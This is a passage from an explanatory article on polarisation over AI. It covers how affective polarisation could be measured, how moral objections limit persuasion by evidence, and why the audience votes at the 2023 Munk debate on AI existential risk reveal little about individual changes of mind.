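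None of these results measures whether people who disagree about AI dislike one another. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, but that question was about the industry rather than people with different opinions. Political scientists usually measure affective polarisation with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). A pollster could easily ask for ratings of "people who think AI may wipe out humanity" and "people who think that is nonsense", then check whether worried and unworried people dislike each other more than Democrats and Republicans do.

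### When opposition becomes moral

Disagreement is more likely to turn into dislike when people come to see the issue as a moral one, a change psychologists call moralisation. Someone who gives up meat for their health probably won't mind what others eat, but someone who thinks killing animals is wrong may well mind.

One test of polarisation is whether better consequences would change a person's mind. In a survey of Americans that Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Paul Rozin published in 2016, about 64% opposed genetically modified food, and 71% of those opponents said it should be prohibited no matter how great the benefits or how small the risks. In similar research on AI, Michael Inzlicht, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, and his colleagues found that many opponents object on moral grounds and would still oppose AI even if it proved beneficial.

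This isn't necessarily irrational, and it isn't denial. Someone who thinks it is wrong to train a model on artists' work without permission may accept every fact about what AI can do and still object, however useful the model is. But it does limit how far evidence can change people's minds. A study showing that a chatbot is safe would be relevant to someone who fears an accident but almost irrelevant to someone who objects to how the company made it.

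Supporters can moralise AI too, as some accelerationists do when they say that delay causes preventable deaths. Some demands to stop AI are also conditional. The 30% who chose a halt in the Quinnipiac poll wanted it to last until somebody could evaluate the systems' safety, so many of them might accept systems that passed.

### The votes at the Munk debate

In June 2023, LeCun and Mitchell debated two safety advocates, Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark, at the Munk Debates, a Canadian series that polls its audience before and after each debate. LeCun and Mitchell opposed the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Audience support for the motion fell from 67% to 64%. The side that gains the most votes wins, so LeCun and Mitchell won even though most of the audience still disagreed with them.

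The debate among four well-known experts moved the balance of opinion in the room only slightly, but the result doesn't show how many people changed their minds. The same three-point fall would result if 3% of the audience switched to LeCun and Mitchell's side and nobody went the other way, or if 20% switched to their side and 17% switched away from it. The rule for choosing a winner also rewards dishonest voting, because a supporter of one side can vote for the other at first and then appear to have been persuaded.

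The audience had chosen to attend a debate about AI, so its votes aren't a measure of public opinion. The motion was also vague, since "poses an existential threat" doesn't specify a probability. Someone whose estimate of the chance of extinction fell from 90% to 5% during the debate could have voted for the motion both before and after it.

For the same reason, the votes can't show whether the debate made the audience more polarised. The organisers could have measured this by asking everyone for a probability before and after the debate and comparing each person's two answers.
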